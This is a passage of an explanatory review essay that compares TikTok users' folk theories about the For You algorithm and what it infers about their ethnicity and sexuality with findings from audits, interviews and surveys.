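Within 200 videos, cooking became about five times as common and sports betting about thirty times as common. The researchers used ChatGPT to decide from descriptions and hashtags whether a video was on topic. In a check against four human raters, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the real figures for cooking are probably a little higher.

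This is good news for anyone who wants a subject that TikTok rarely shows to new users, provided that TikTok has enough videos about it. But even though these accounts consistently followed a single interest, most of the videos they got were about something else. In Mosnar and colleagues' audit, accounts with a broader set of interests got matching videos about 36% of the time. This suggests that a user who consistently engages with videos about her interests for months can still expect many unrelated ones.

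To see whether rejecting a topic works at all, Kaplan and colleagues first ran a smaller test on cooking. Clones that kept watching got 30.5% cooking videos, clones that skipped them got 16%, and clones that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75%, which was statistically no different from the baseline. Each figure comes from 400 videos across two accounts. A two-proportion z-test shows how surprising such a gap would be if the behaviour had made no difference. For watching against skipping, the counts are 122 and 64 out of 400, or 23.25% overall, and

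z = (0.305 − 0.16) / √(0.2325 × 0.7675 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 4.9

The researchers required a z of about 2.6, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck.

The scripts pressed "Not Interested" after playing the video in full, so the button outweighed a complete view, which signals interest. The button worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 main runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

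Despite the apparent conflict, Kaplan and colleagues think these results are compatible with the experience of the people Vera and Ghosh interviewed, who couldn't get rid of wedding videos or "that girl" videos. Kaplan and colleagues' scripts rejected every video on the topic that they detected, which few people manage. A statistically clear drop may also leave more of the topic than a user will tolerate. For example, someone who has just called off an engagement will hardly notice even a large drop, from 30% wedding videos to 16%.

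When accounts that had skipped videos on a topic began watching them again, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs. After "Not Interested", it returned in five. One likely reason is that the button had left few such videos in the feed, so the account had little to watch when its behaviour changed. The topic's return suits someone who enjoys it again, but it is worse for someone who has spent weeks removing skits that mock Mexicans and then watches several to the end because they make her angry.

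### Whether likes and follows work

All 19 of Lutz and Aragon's interviewees said they followed Latinx creators, and they also named likes as a factor in what they were shown. The audits disagree about these factors, partly for technical reasons.

In 2021, following had the largest effect of the factors Boeker and Urman tested. One of their accounts followed a random creator in every other session. It had followed only one of the four creators that then appeared most often in its feed. Boeker and Urman suggest that the other three resembled the creators it did follow. Users who follow one Salvadoran cook and expect to see others hold a similar belief.

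Liking also changed the feed, but the effect depended on what the account liked. Random likes had little effect, while likes that fitted a set of interests, or went to particular creators or sounds, had more. Watching some videos for longer had about the same effect as liking. The paper's abstract ranks liking slightly above watch time and its results section reverses the order, so the difference was evidently small.

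When Mosnar and colleagues ran their version in 2025, watch time had the strongest effect and following had the second strongest. Watching part of a video had little effect, watching all of it once or twice had somewhat more, and watching it four times had a strong effect. With likes, the share of videos matching the account's interests fell at first, began to rise after about 1,000 videos, and eventually exceeded the share that watching produced. If that pattern is real, a user who judges by the next 20 videos would conclude that likes backfire.

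The 2025 ranking doesn't establish that likes and follows have become weaker, because the recommender may never have received many of the signals that the audit was supposed to measure. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts, and the likes and follows were missing for most of them. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website, whereas likes and follows made in the mobile app were recorded as expected. The watch histories were almost complete, so the finding on watch time stands. Kaplan and colleagues could have settled the question on the mobile app, but they wanted to avoid affecting real creators and chose not to like or follow anything.

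Masood and colleagues collected the TikTok histories of 100 real users and analysed the content of 2.65 million videos in them. They fed each video's images and sound into an AI model and reduced the output to a list of 100 numbers, so that similar videos end up close together. For instance, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, and each was about 57 or 58 units from a video of a musical event. The researchers also sorted the videos into 100 clusters. They then showed 22 people one pair of videos from the same cluster and one pair from different clusters, and the participants picked the matching pair 85% of the time.

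With this measure they compared the videos just before a like with those just after it. If a like immediately brought similar videos, the later ones should be closer to the liked video. Instead, across about 83,000 likes, the ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before. With 100 videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35 units, almost nothing. The pattern was the same for about 40,000 shares.

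Masood and colleagues offer two explanations for why similar videos became less common after a like. A run of similar videos may put people in the mood to like one, or TikTok may treat a like as a sign that interest has peaked and show something new. The first explanation seems sufficient, since a run of similar videos will usually end soon whether or not the user likes one. Loading also plays a part. TikTok's website loaded between 5 and 11 videos at a time, so some of the videos shown after a like had probably loaded before it.

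This is strong evidence against an immediate effect of likes, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one. If liking Latinx videos raised their share of a feed from 5% to 8% over the following month, a comparison of neighbouring videos would not detect it. Users who like videos to improve their feed over the next month may well be right that it works.

### Country, language and time

Several of Lutz and Aragon's interviewees thought TikTok used their location, and audits support this at the country level. Boeker and Urman found that the feeds of two accounts in the United States had more videos in common than either had with the feed of an account in Canada, even though all the accounts used English. When they moved accounts back and forth between Germany and the United States, the feeds matched the new location.

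Language settings mattered less. US accounts set to German or Spanish still got mostly English videos, though two accounts set to French resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. This suggests that when a Cuban immigrant in California switches his app to Spanish, the setting probably has little effect on what he sees. Following Hispanic accounts, which he also does, is likely to have more effect.

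Mosnar and colleagues compared the United States with France, Germany, Romania and Ukraine and again found a strong effect of location, though its size depends on the measure. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States, apart from Germany, where TikTok flagged the account early. By a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share one hashtag, similarity was about 65% across countries and 80 to 90% within the United States.

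The Tejana woman's theory was about Texas rather than the United States as a whole. It has some indirect support, because TikTok clearly uses location for something, but none of these audits compared two American states or cities, for example by testing whether an account in Houston is shown more videos of Texan streets than one in Philadelphia with the same history.

In the donated histories, which show how feeds develop over months, Masood and colleagues found that the average number of likes on the videos TikTok recommended fell steadily, by about 617 a day, while the time people spent watching rose. They conclude that feeds become more individual, with fewer hits and more niche videos. This fits what many interviewees reported, but the number of likes is only an indirect sign of how individual a feed is. In Mosnar and colleagues' audit, videos also became less popular over time for the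 control accounts, which had no particular interest, and Boeker and Urman found no consistent difference between accounts that interacted and accounts that didn't.

On a typical day, people spent about half their time on five of the 100 clusters, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, people's top five clusters took up only about 22% of their time. So a feed can fill with one kind of video on Tuesday and drop it on Wednesday without the user having done anything unusual. Someone who searched for Peruvian videos on Monday will be tempted to think that her search filled Tuesday's feed with them and that she did something to make them disappear on Wednesday.

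Users also might not be happier if they got everything they asked for. In a study by Masood and colleagues, 68 people browsed TikTok for two ten-minute sessions and rated each one. They rated the content higher in sessions that differed more from their past viewing. The effect was small, and the participants were mostly young people using an unfamiliar browser version of TikTok, but the result fits with TikTok's practice of mixing in things a user hasn't watched before.

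### TikTok's own explanations

Users could check their theories against TikTok's "Why this video" button if its answers were reliable. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested those answers in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, using automated accounts that liked, shared, followed or did none of these things. According to Mosnar and colleagues' summary, many of the reasons TikTok gave were generic, such as that a video was popular in the user's country, and others referred to things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

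The generic reasons may be true, since country does affect the feed, but they don't help users choose between theories. A Mexican American in Los Angeles who wonders whether TikTok showed her a video because of her surname, her friends or her viewing learns nothing from being told that it is popular in the United States. The reasons that cite comments the user never made are worse. A user who does comment now and then couldn't tell that TikTok had made a mistake, and the mistake would make her more confident in a theory it happened to support.

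There may also be no short, accurate explanation of why TikTok showed someone many of the videos in their feed. Masood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would watch more than a tenth of a given video, using its content, the time of day and how long the person had been scrolling. The model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TikTok has far more data and presumably does better, but its prediction still combines many weak signals, so a sentence on a button can't explain it accurately.

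### Checking the users' list

The table sets the interviewees' main theories beside these measurements, with watch time added.

| Theory | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Following creators brings similar creators | Supported on the website in 2021; the 2025 test may not have registered follows |
| Liking videos brings more like them | Weak to moderate support over time; contradicted as an immediate effect |
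| Searching brings more of the topic | Plausible, but not tested separately |
| Location affects the feed | Supported for countries; untested for states and cities |
| A Hispanic name affects the feed | Untested |
| Friends' messages affect the feed | Untested |
| TikTok eavesdrops | Unnecessary to explain the feed; no direct test in these audits |
| Watch time (not on the interviewees' list) | Strongly supported, on the website and in the app |

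There is more evidence that searching has an effect than the table shows. Kaplan and colleagues started each account off with a search, so searching contributed to the 44.5%. The clones in the smaller cooking test, which had the same For You history but not the search, got 30.5% while they kept watching. The missing search may explain some of that difference, but the two figures come from different stages of the experiment, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The accounts that the researchers used to check cloning never searched and still got many more cooking videos than the baselines, so searching may help but isn't necessary.

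The audits show only that TikTok doesn't need a user's name to personalise a feed. Kaplan and colleagues skipped the prompt for a nickname, Mosnar and colleagues gave their accounts random names, and the feeds still became personalised. However, in an earlier audit, which Mosnar and colleagues summarise, Kaplan and Sapiezynski found that age had the most effect on the videos and advertisements an account received. A surname might have an effect too.

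Researchers could easily test whether a name affects the feed by building up an account that watches some Mexican American videos, cloning it, calling one copy García and the other Miller, and comparing their feeds. With 400 videos from each version, as in the cooking test, they could detect a large effect but not a subtle one. If 10% of Miller's videos were Mexican, García's share would have to be above 16% to pass the same statistical threshold. Most interviewees who mentioned their names were suggesting only a small effect, and it would take many more accounts to rule that out.

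The effect of friends' messages would be harder to test, because researchers would have to separate it from the effect of watching the videos sent. Kaplan and colleagues used accounts with no friends and denied TikTok access to the phone's contacts. Researchers could send the same videos to two accounts, open them on only one, and see whether either feed changed. If only that account's feed changed, the recipient's own watch time would be the simplest explanation.

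Nine interviewees suspected that TikTok was eavesdropping through their phones' microphones, which would be the most serious of the theories if true. The emulated phones presumably had no conversations to pick up, yet their feeds became full of cooking within 200 videos. So TikTok can produce an uncannily accurate feed without a microphone, though this doesn't show that it never uses one.

In 2018, Elleen Pan and colleagues examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found no sign that any of them secretly recorded sound and sent it out, though some sent out images or recordings of the phone's screen without telling the user. The study is old, software rather than people operated the apps, and an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only a few keywords would have been hard to catch. The findings make secret sound recording look unlikely as a general practice, but the study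 didn't test TikTok as it is now.

A better reason to doubt the theory is that the feed could produce the same result in simpler ways. A family that talks about a cousin's quinceañera in the kitchen has probably also searched for dresses, sent each other videos and lingered on clips of parties, but the conversation is the part they remember.

Watch time could also explain much of the rest of the list, since people who follow accounts, search, and open their friends' videos also watch many of those videos to the end. The main exception is the "Not Interested" button, which works even on a video the user has watched in full. The evidence for the effect of watch time is unusually consistent across the website and the app, and across audits four years apart.

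### What the audits leave out

All of these measurements concern topics such as cooking, fitness, betting, pets and video games. None of the sock puppets was designed to seek Latinx, Black or queer content. Researchers have good practical reasons for leaving it out, since software can recognise a recipe from its description but can't easily tell that the walls behind a dancer are in Texas. Ethnic content also spans several topics. Mexican American videos include recipes, music, jokes about grandmothers and advice on immigration law, and a recommender that treats these as four interests could show a user plenty of one and none of the others.

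Even the analysis of what videos look and sound like has the same limitation. The clusters that Masood and colleagues describe are mostly formats, such as people talking to the camera while they cook. Videos by a Salvadoran cook and a Korean cook could easily fall into the same cluster, and the analysis would then show no change if a user started getting one instead of the other. About 12% of the donors were Hispanic, so the data may contain a partial answer, but the researchers looked only at overall trends. Fallon Parfaite, whose dissertation examines racial identity and the For You Page, describes Black users as understudied in research on algorithmic identity.

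Watch time probably works for identity-relevant content as it does for cooking, because there is no obvious reason to think the recommender treats the two differently. But a small supply of Afrolatinx videos, or a tendency to group them with other Latinx videos, could leave a viewer with much less than 44.5%, however carefully she watched.

The audits are also getting old. Boeker and Urman's data are from 2021 and Mosnar and colleagues' from early 2025. Masood and colleagues say they finished collecting and analysing their data before the new US terms of January 2026. Kaplan and colleagues' work probably dates from before then too, since they last visited the web pages they cite in the first half of 2025. If the joint venture retrains the recommender on US data, the strength of each signal could change. Watching will probably remain important, since almost any system that predicts engagement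 would use it, but how the other signals would rank is unknown.

### Feeling sure and being right

Users tend to be more confident in their explanations than the evidence justifies, especially younger users. In *Confident kids, cautious elders*, Chung (2026) surveyed 1,205 US adults, asking them to rate their understanding of how algorithms select and rank content and then measuring what they knew. Younger people rated themselves significantly higher, but actual awareness was about the same at every age. The more platforms someone used each day, the more their confidence exceeded their knowledge. Chung attributes this to people mistaking familiarity for understanding, although a survey taken at a single time can't prove that heavy use causes overconfidence.

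Lutz and Aragon's interviewees were TikTok users aged 19 to 34, so they belong to the group in which Chung found the most overconfidence. But Chung measured general awareness, such as whether people know that platforms filter content and use personal data. A 22-year-old could do no better than a 70-year-old on such questions and still know much more about TikTok in particular, including how to stop it from showing wedding videos.

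*When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) found that young adults who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less likely to correct it or to engage with opposing views. Chung suggests that they may have felt they had little power over the system.

A false theory can still lead someone to do the right thing. Suppose a user believes that liking a video immediately brings more like it. She stops on every Peruvian video to like it, often watches to the end, and opens the creator's profile. Over the next few weeks, her feed fills with Peruvian videos. Her theory is wrong about the speed and perhaps about the cause, but it has made her watch what she wants to see more of. Similarly, a participant in Popowski and colleagues' experiment predicted a feed well by ranking shorter posts first.

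A user's beliefs about why she sees certain videos can cause problems when she wants to see fewer of them. If she believes that only likes count, she may watch an insulting skit three times and read the comments, confident that this won't affect her recommendations because she never tapped the heart. If she believes that TikTok chooses videos based on her surname, she has no reason to do anything. Knowing about watch time and the "Not Interested" button would be more useful for removing videos than anything else on the list.

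Teaching everyone how the recommender currently works would help for a while, but the lesson would go out of date. In 2021 it would have presented following as the most important signal, and by 2025 that would have changed to watching. DeVito proposes an algorithmic literacy that helps people form their own theories as platforms change. For a TikTok user, that might mean learning to count 200 videos instead of 20, to change one habit at a time, and to try the button before concluding that her name is the cause.

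## What users think TikTok has concluded about their identity

Users also infer what TikTok believes about them from the videos they get. A woman whose feed keeps bringing her Mexican videos may conclude that TikTok knows she is Mexican. She is assuming that the videos are about Mexicans, that TikTok picked them for her, and that it did so because she is Mexican. The last assumption is the riskiest, because TikTok can fill her feed with Mexican videos by predicting her behaviour, even if it has no record of her ethnicity.

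Users have to judge which videos are about their identity. When Lutz and Aragon asked 19 interviewees to rank photographs of creators, 16 relied on facial features and hair, 14 on thoughts of relatives or friends, 14 on clothes and accessories, and 12 on stereotypes or the media. All the photographs came from TikTok's search results for the identity in question, and interviewees agreed that anyone pictured could have that identity. Yet they left out faces they saw as Black more often than other faces. A Mexican viewer who does the same with her feed will overlook some videos by Black Mexican creators and so underestimate how much Mexican content TikTok shows her.

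### Latinx, but not always anything finer

TikTok seems to ask users about their background only rarely. Two interviewees remembered a pop-up asking whether they knew Spanish. Otherwise the interviewees had to guess what TikTok knew, and according to Lutz and Aragon, most felt that it had classed them only as Latinx. Mexican interviewees, however, felt strongly that TikTok knew they were Mexican. One of them, a 22-year-old in Portland, said the algorithm seemed to know this already, "for some reason". The Tejana woman in Philadelphia, who is also of Mexican descent, thought TikTok knew only that she was Latina and was "still trying to guess more".

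The counts in the paper are harder to interpret than this summary suggests.

| What interviewees thought about TikTok | Interviewees (of 19) | Mexican | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has data confirming that they are Latinx | 6 | Not given | Not given |
| It has data about their ethnicity | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| It links them with a non-ethnic identity, such as Chicano | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| It is confused or has conflicting data | 4 | Not given | Not given |

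Lutz and Aragon call the view in the top row overwhelming, though only six of the 19 interviewees (32%) held it. Seven of the 11 Mexican interviewees (64%) thought TikTok had data about their ethnicity, compared with six of the other eight (75%), so the counts also don't show that Mexicans felt recognised more often.

Perhaps all 13 thought TikTok had classed them in some way, seven as Mexican and six as simply Latinx. That would explain why the two figures add up to 13, and why the paper later mentions seven Mexican interviewees who said TikTok knew their ethnicity. If nobody else felt recognised by nationality, the difference between Mexicans and the others would be real. If being Mexican made no difference, the chance of all seven being among the 11 Mexicans would be C(11, 7) / C(19, 7) = 330 / 50,388, or about 0.7%. But this is only a guess at what Lutz and Aragon mean, because they don't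 set out the numbers this way.

Even a real difference wouldn't prove that TikTok can tell Mexicans from other Latinx users. As an invented example, suppose it sent every Latinx user 20 videos from the same pool, in which 60% of the videos were Mexican and 3% were Bolivian. A Mexican user would get about 12 videos about her own background and conclude that TikTok knew her nationality. A Bolivian user would usually get one or none and conclude that it knew only that he was Latino. Some Mexican interviewees had a similar idea, suggesting that TikTok may be primed to guess Mexican before any other ethnicity.

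The four people who thought the algorithm was confused said it showed them one ethnicity for a time and then switched. The woman in Boston with a Peruvian partner and a Guatemalan friend concluded that TikTok had classified her as "mixed Hispanic". A man in San Francisco said, "I confuse it so much," and added that you can't tell from his feed where he is from. He has roots in both Bolivia and Cuba, so a feed that moved between the two would have matched his background.

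Calling the algorithm confused assumes that it is trying to identify one ethnicity. If it is only predicting what people will watch, the Boston woman's mixture of Mexican, Peruvian and Guatemalan videos may be an accurate prediction. Switching is also normal, since Masood and colleagues found that the kinds of video people watch most change from day to day. Someone whose feed switches from Cuban to Mexican videos may think TikTok has revised its guess about her ethnicity, although the same switching happens with cooking and football videos.

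### The feed as a reflection

Users make similar inferences about their tastes, hobbies and past selves. *The Algorithmic Crystal* (Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2022) examines how people see the algorithm in relation to their whole idea of who they are. It draws on interviews conducted between February and May 2021 with 24 students from two community colleges and a private university in California, who took part for course credit. Eleven were Hispanic or Latino, and 18 were women.

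Most of the users, especially the heavy ones, believed that the algorithm learned who they were from traces of their behaviour. They judged it by how many of their interests it covered and how quickly it adapted when those interests changed. One woman was sick of Instagram's Explore page because it was still full of Disney, which she had loved at 16. She said TikTok had picked up on her tastes almost immediately. It also returned to old ones. Frog videos might disappear from her feed for a while, but she was confident they would come back.

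The crystal in the title is a metaphor for this. Crystals reflect light, have many facets and can grow into new shapes, and participants thought a good algorithm reflected their many sides and changed as they did. Crystals also bend light and split it into colours, which Lee and colleagues compare to how users recognise one part of themselves in each stranger in the feed and feel a brief connection with many separate groups.

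One participant was a Mexican woman who had struggled to learn Spanish. For a long time, her feed showed her videos about "no sabo" kids, people of Latin American descent who don't speak much Spanish. (The name is a learner's mistake for *no sé*, "I don't know".) She enjoyed seeing how many people loved being Mexican without speaking the language, and she recognised herself in them, though she apparently never spoke to them.

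Lee and colleagues treat ethnicity and an interest in frogs as facets of the same self, and users can experience them that way, but viewing habits are a safer basis for inferring an interest than an ethnicity. Someone who watches every frog video to the end likes frogs, so TikTok's prediction matches her idea of herself almost by definition. If she watches every Mexican video to the end, she may be Mexican, but she may also have a Mexican husband or be learning Spanish. Going from "TikTok knows I like this" to "TikTok knows I am this" requires a further inference, which users can easily miss when the conclusion happens to be true.

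Users also treat hits and misses differently. In late 2021, according to Lee and colleagues, TikTok began to favour videos with high view counts, and thousands of users thought their feeds had broken. A news headline at the time described users ending up on "straight TikTok". If a feed full of queer videos shows that TikTok knows someone is queer, these users should have concluded that TikTok had decided they were straight, but they blamed a glitch. Counting only the hits as evidence makes TikTok seem to know a great deal about its users, however often it misses.

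Some participants thought their feed reflected them accurately but disliked what it showed, such as videos about snack foods they were trying to resist. Others wanted it to reflect the person they hoped to become. A white woman noticed that she was seeing mostly white creators and, at the time of the Black Lives Matter protests, began to like videos by Black creators. A few took low view counts as a sign that the feed had found something unusual in them. One said that getting deep enough into a niche made you feel "really important". Low view counts are weak evidence of this, because in Mosnar and colleagues' audit TikTok showed less popular videos over time even to accounts with no particular interests.

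The interviews may have encouraged participants to think of the algorithm as having opinions about them. One of the 32 questions asked them to describe it as if it were a person. A participant called it a people-pleaser, another compared it to a Pokémon that turns into you, and a third said it gave you whatever you wanted so that you wouldn't leave. In everyday use, without that prompt, they may think only that the feed is good today. The sample also included few LGBTQ+ people, so the interviews provide little evidence about users for whom being recognised can be dangerous.

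### How Black users think the algorithm reads race

For many Black users, a feed that responds to race can be welcome or insulting. In *‘Filtered Out’ but Not Forgotten*, a three-paper dissertation, Parfaite (2024) examines what they think the algorithm does with their racial identity. Parfaite is a Black woman and a keen TikTok user who used to make videos. She says her subject is what users perceive, and she doesn't mean to present the algorithm as inherently racist.

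Her first paper analyses 138 TikTok videos in which Black creators talk about the For You algorithm, along with viewers' comments. In April 2024, after a hashtag search had returned almost nothing relevant, she searched for phrases such as "black fyp", collected more than 500 videos and discarded those that were off topic. She used critical technocultural discourse analysis, which interprets a technology and what people say about it through cultural theory. TikTok's search ranking determined which videos she saw, and people who make videos about the algorithm probably have stronger views than most. The paper can therefore show what Black users believe, but not how common those beliefs are.

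The creators thought the algorithm responded to their race, but they used "bias" as both praise and complaint. Some felt validated because the feed seemed to know them. Others felt that it stereotyped them or reduced them to one trait. Parfaite sorts their responses into tactical, experimental and critical engagement, which often overlap.

Some users try to steer their feeds, which is called tactical engagement. One woman said she followed more than 2,500 accounts, all of them Black, and that if she liked even one video by a white creator, her whole feed filled with white creators. She advised others to save sounds only from Black creators and to use "Not Interested" freely. Commenters said it took them three or four days, or ten, to get the feed they wanted. One wrote that white creators came back after more than a day off the app. These users seem to believe that TikTok infers a person's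 race from the creators they engage with, and that this inference fades quickly. A simpler possibility is that feeds contain many unrelated videos anyway, and that people who have worked hard to remove white creators notice each one that comes back.

Experimental engagement means testing the algorithm. A creator who suspected that TikTok held back darker-skinned people used a filter to lighten her skin, and said those videos went viral. She and others concluded that TikTok detects skin tone in the picture. In this theory, the system would identify someone as Black from their face, regardless of their behavior. One creator's comparison can't establish that, because views vary widely between videos. In Parfaite's sample, some videos had 300 plays and others more than 100,000.

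In another test, a creator called Toxic Chef asked Black women to like, share and comment on one another's videos to "break" the algorithm. Her post did better than any she had made in about five years. Her views then fell as she kept experimenting, and she began to wonder whether TikTok was suppressing her in particular.

Critical engagement means watching the feed warily without necessarily trying to change it. One creator warned that videos of Black people criticising each other were reaching unusually large audiences, and asked others to notice what TikTok rewarded. Some people blamed the algorithm, while others blamed racism among TikTok's users. Another creator was delighted that her feed had switched from famous influencers to Black women with regular jobs, and said she didn't know what she had done differently.

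Parfaite's second paper uses a survey of Black TikTok users to measure how recognised they feel. Its two scales come from Taylor and Choi (2022), who adapted them from research on close relationships. Perceived responsiveness is how far users believe the algorithm understands, validates and supports who they are. Perceived insensitivity is how far they believe it misjudges or undermines them. The scales are separate, so the same person can score high on both.

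| Users who scored higher on... | Responsiveness | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality: how important race is to their idea of themselves | Higher | Higher |
| Salience: how prominent race is for them in a given situation | Higher | No clear link |
| Awareness that the feed is filtered and uses their data | Not reported in the paper's summary | Higher |

The result for centrality makes sense if people who care more about being Black pay closer attention to race in the feed and so notice more of both its successes and its failures. The result for awareness contradicts earlier research, which linked awareness with less insensitivity. Parfaite suggests that Black users who understand personalisation may be more alert to bias. The reverse is also possible, as users may learn how the feed works because it keeps getting them wrong. The survey only shows associations, so it can't settle which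 explanation is right.

The third paper combines the videos and the survey in a theory of "algorithmic dissonance", Parfaite's term for the conflicting emotions and beliefs that Black users have about a feed they see as racially biased. Parfaite thinks it is better to see constant friction between users and platforms than to argue, as researchers often do, about which has more power. "Algorithmic dissonance" fits the people who both praised their feeds and complained about them. But a user can score high on both scales without any inner conflict, since she can consistently think that TikTok is right about her taste in comedy and wrong to send her videos that insult Black women.

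### The claim that TikTok knew first

In July 2026, several outlets reported that TikTok might know people were queer before they did. The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?*, which first appeared in the magazine *Them*, says a new study found this. The idea had already appeared in 2020, when the website Repeller published Amalie MacGowan's *The TikTok Algorithm Knew My Sexuality Better Than I Did*.

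Justin Ellis of the University of Newcastle in Australia says in the university's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) that "several" participants in a study told the researchers the algorithm had known they were queer before they did. The university does not say how many. The study, of which Ellis is the lead author, appeared in the journal *Gender, Place & Culture* and consists of in-depth interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60 in two Australian metropolitan centres.

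Ellis calls this "algorithmic outing", in which a platform infers someone's LGBTQ+ identity from signals such as likes, follows and how long they linger on a post, and reveals it through its recommendations. The interviews were more broadly about "hybrid spaces", such as cafés, buses, workplaces and nightclubs, where people are online and in company at once. In a recruitment notice for what appears to be the same project, *LGBTQIA+ engagement with ‘hybrid spaces’ in the Hunter* (2023), the University of Newcastle invites people to discuss their experiences of such places, with no mention of testing an algorithm.

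Some participants found the experience validating, while others found it confronting or frightening, particularly if it happened where other people could see the screen. A 25-year-old lesbian said that scrolling on a profile without her name helped her explore her identity. Some used several accounts or watched without posting, and some discovered LGBTQ+ places near them through their feeds. Others worried that location-based recommendations might expose an identity they weren't ready to share. Participants suggested clearer consent and a way to leave sensitive content quickly.

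The study is good evidence that people have these experiences and that they can be upsetting. It can't show how often TikTok is right, because everyone in it was LGBTQ+. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 new users are queer or will later see themselves that way. TikTok soon sends a lot of queer videos to 60% of them, and also to 10% of the other 920, who perhaps enjoy the jokes or the clothes. The numbers are invented, but the sum is simple:

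Share of these feeds that belong to queer users = 48 / (48 + 92) ≈ 34%

So about two thirds of the people with such feeds would not be queer. They would probably think nothing of it, and a study of LGBTQ+ adults would not include them. It would include some of the other 48, each of whom could truthfully say that TikTok showed them queer videos before they came out, even to themselves. Memory may add to the effect, since people who have since come out will look back on those videos as a sign.

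### Inferring, matching or shaping

"TikTok knew I was gay" can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Reading | What happened | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok inferred an identity | The system formed something equivalent to "this user is queer" and chose videos accordingly | TikTok's internal records |
| TikTok matched viewing patterns | The user lingered on certain videos and got others that similar viewers had watched | Test accounts that differ only in what they watch |
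| The feed helped shape the identity | The videos gave the user words, examples and company, and so a new way of seeing themselves | Following people from before they had decided |

Matching is probably enough to explain the feeds that participants described, just as Kaplan and colleagues' accounts could get feeds full of cooking without the system having any concept of a cook. It also explains how TikTok could seem to notice something about users before they do, since the app keeps track of watch time and people don't. For example, a woman might linger on videos of female couples for weeks before she asks herself why.

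A user can't tell from her feed alone whether TikTok has inferred her identity, because it could show her the same videos by matching them to what she watches, without storing a label. In Europe, she could request her data, as Mosnar and colleagues did for their test accounts, and look for a label. Even if she found none, a system that groups people by what they watch can put many queer users close together without naming the group, and anyone with access to those groups might be able to pick out queer users fairly well. Whether TikTok stores a label affects how it could use the information, but in either case a colleague who glances at her phone could see the videos.

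A 2018 dissertation by Megan French, cited by Lee and colleagues, indicates that what an algorithm tells people may change how they see themselves. The 25-year-old lesbian made a milder claim, that scrolling had helped her explore. Videos may have influenced her by giving her words for feelings she already had, but that is very different from making her a lesbian.

Matching and shaping can also work together. A user lingers on a few queer videos out of curiosity, and TikTok sends more. Some describe experiences she recognises, so she watches those to the end and gets others like them. When she comes out a few months later, she remembers that her feed was full of queer videos at the start. Her memory is accurate, but the videos also influenced the conclusion they seemed to predict. To separate matching from shaping, researchers would need to follow people who were still unsure, perhaps with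 repeated prompts like those DeVito used for seven weeks. They would also need to find these people without outing them.

Users can check TikTok's guesses about their ethnicity more easily than its guesses about their sexuality, because most people know where their families come from, while some are still working out their sexuality. But feeds can shape ethnic identity too. The Mexican woman in Lee and colleagues' study already knew that she was Mexican and spoke little Spanish. On TikTok she learned that there was a name for people like her, and that many of them were proud to be Mexican.

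## How users explain stereotypes and mismatched content in their feeds

Seven of the 19 people whom Lutz and Aragon interviewed said that unwelcome videos sometimes appeared in the feeds they had worked to fill with Latinx content. These were jokes based on stereotypes, upsetting news with hostile comments, and videos in Spanish that they hadn't asked for.

A 21-year-old from Mexico living in Seattle said her feed was sometimes "messed up", when it showed her skits about characters such as the drunk *tío* (uncle). She particularly disliked them when the performer wasn't from the community. The woman in Boston with the Peruvian partner saw a video in which people said border officers had shot across the river and hurt someone. The comments, some of them hostile, reminded her that TikTok was "not just your niche space". The Tejana woman in Philadelphia speaks only a little Spanish and was frustrated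 when people in videos spoke it at length.

The interviewees thought the recommender had linked these videos with ones they liked. They believed the skits were popular on other parts of TikTok and had reached them through related hashtags. Their explanations for welcome videos were much more personal, citing their own follows, their names or what TikTok knew about them. Lee and colleagues found a similar difference among users who blamed a glitch when they suddenly got "straight TikTok". Here, though, the impersonal explanation is probably better, because a recommender that matches viewing habits can easily show someone a video that other people enjoyed.

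Lutz and Aragon write that the interviewees felt sad and betrayed, and that the stereotypes disappointed but did not surprise them. The interviewees had encountered these stereotypes long before TikTok, which may be why they weren't surprised. But they had put effort into their feeds and may have felt betrayed because they expected to be safe from the stereotypes there.

The recommender usually got the subject right. A drunk-uncle skit, for example, is about Latinx people and has the same format as videos that Latinx users enjoy. Of the 59 survey respondents, 73% had seen skits and other creative Latinx videos, and 11 of the 19 interviewees mentioned comedy or memes. Whether a skit was unwelcome depended on who was joking and in what spirit, which can't be determined from its hashtag or topic.

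### What the survey shows

Of the survey respondents, 86% said the feed made them happy, but 53% had seen violent content about Latinx people and culture, and 42% had seen false information. If these percentages refer to all 59 people, at least 39% were happy with their feed and had also seen violent content about their own group. So happiness with the feed is a poor measure of whether it contains harmful content. But someone who saw a single violent video would count in the 53%, so the figures don't show how often people saw such content.

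Spanish was far more common, and 91.5% of respondents saw videos in it. For 44%, the feed was mostly English with some Spanish, and for 36% the split was about even. Yet 22% weren't fluent or fully comfortable in Spanish, and another 7% had no Hispanic heritage because their families came from Brazil, Aruba or Jamaica. Only five respondents saw no Spanish, so at least 12 of the roughly 17 people in these two groups saw Spanish videos.

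Lutz and Aragon didn't survey anyone who wasn't Latinx, so the 91.5% is hard to interpret. Many other Americans who use TikTok for years must also see a video in Spanish at some point. An even split between two languages is unlikely to arise in that way, but it might reflect what those respondents chose to watch. The two interviewees who didn't speak English saw no English videos, as one would expect if they skipped them. (The study also says that 18 of the 19 interviewees got both languages, which can't be right if two got no English.)

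Whether interviewees welcomed Spanish in their feeds depended on their history. One man from a Bolivian family called Spanish a source of pride and unity. Other interviewees' parents hadn't taught them Spanish, often to protect them from discrimination, and Spanish videos could make these interviewees feel like impostors. Some felt less alone watching "no sabo" videos, as the Mexican woman in Lee and colleagues' study did. But the young woman of Indigenous descent who watched videos from her family's region said that Indigenous people may find the label insulting, because some of them speak English and an Indigenous language and never learned Spanish.

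### Algorithmic identity compression

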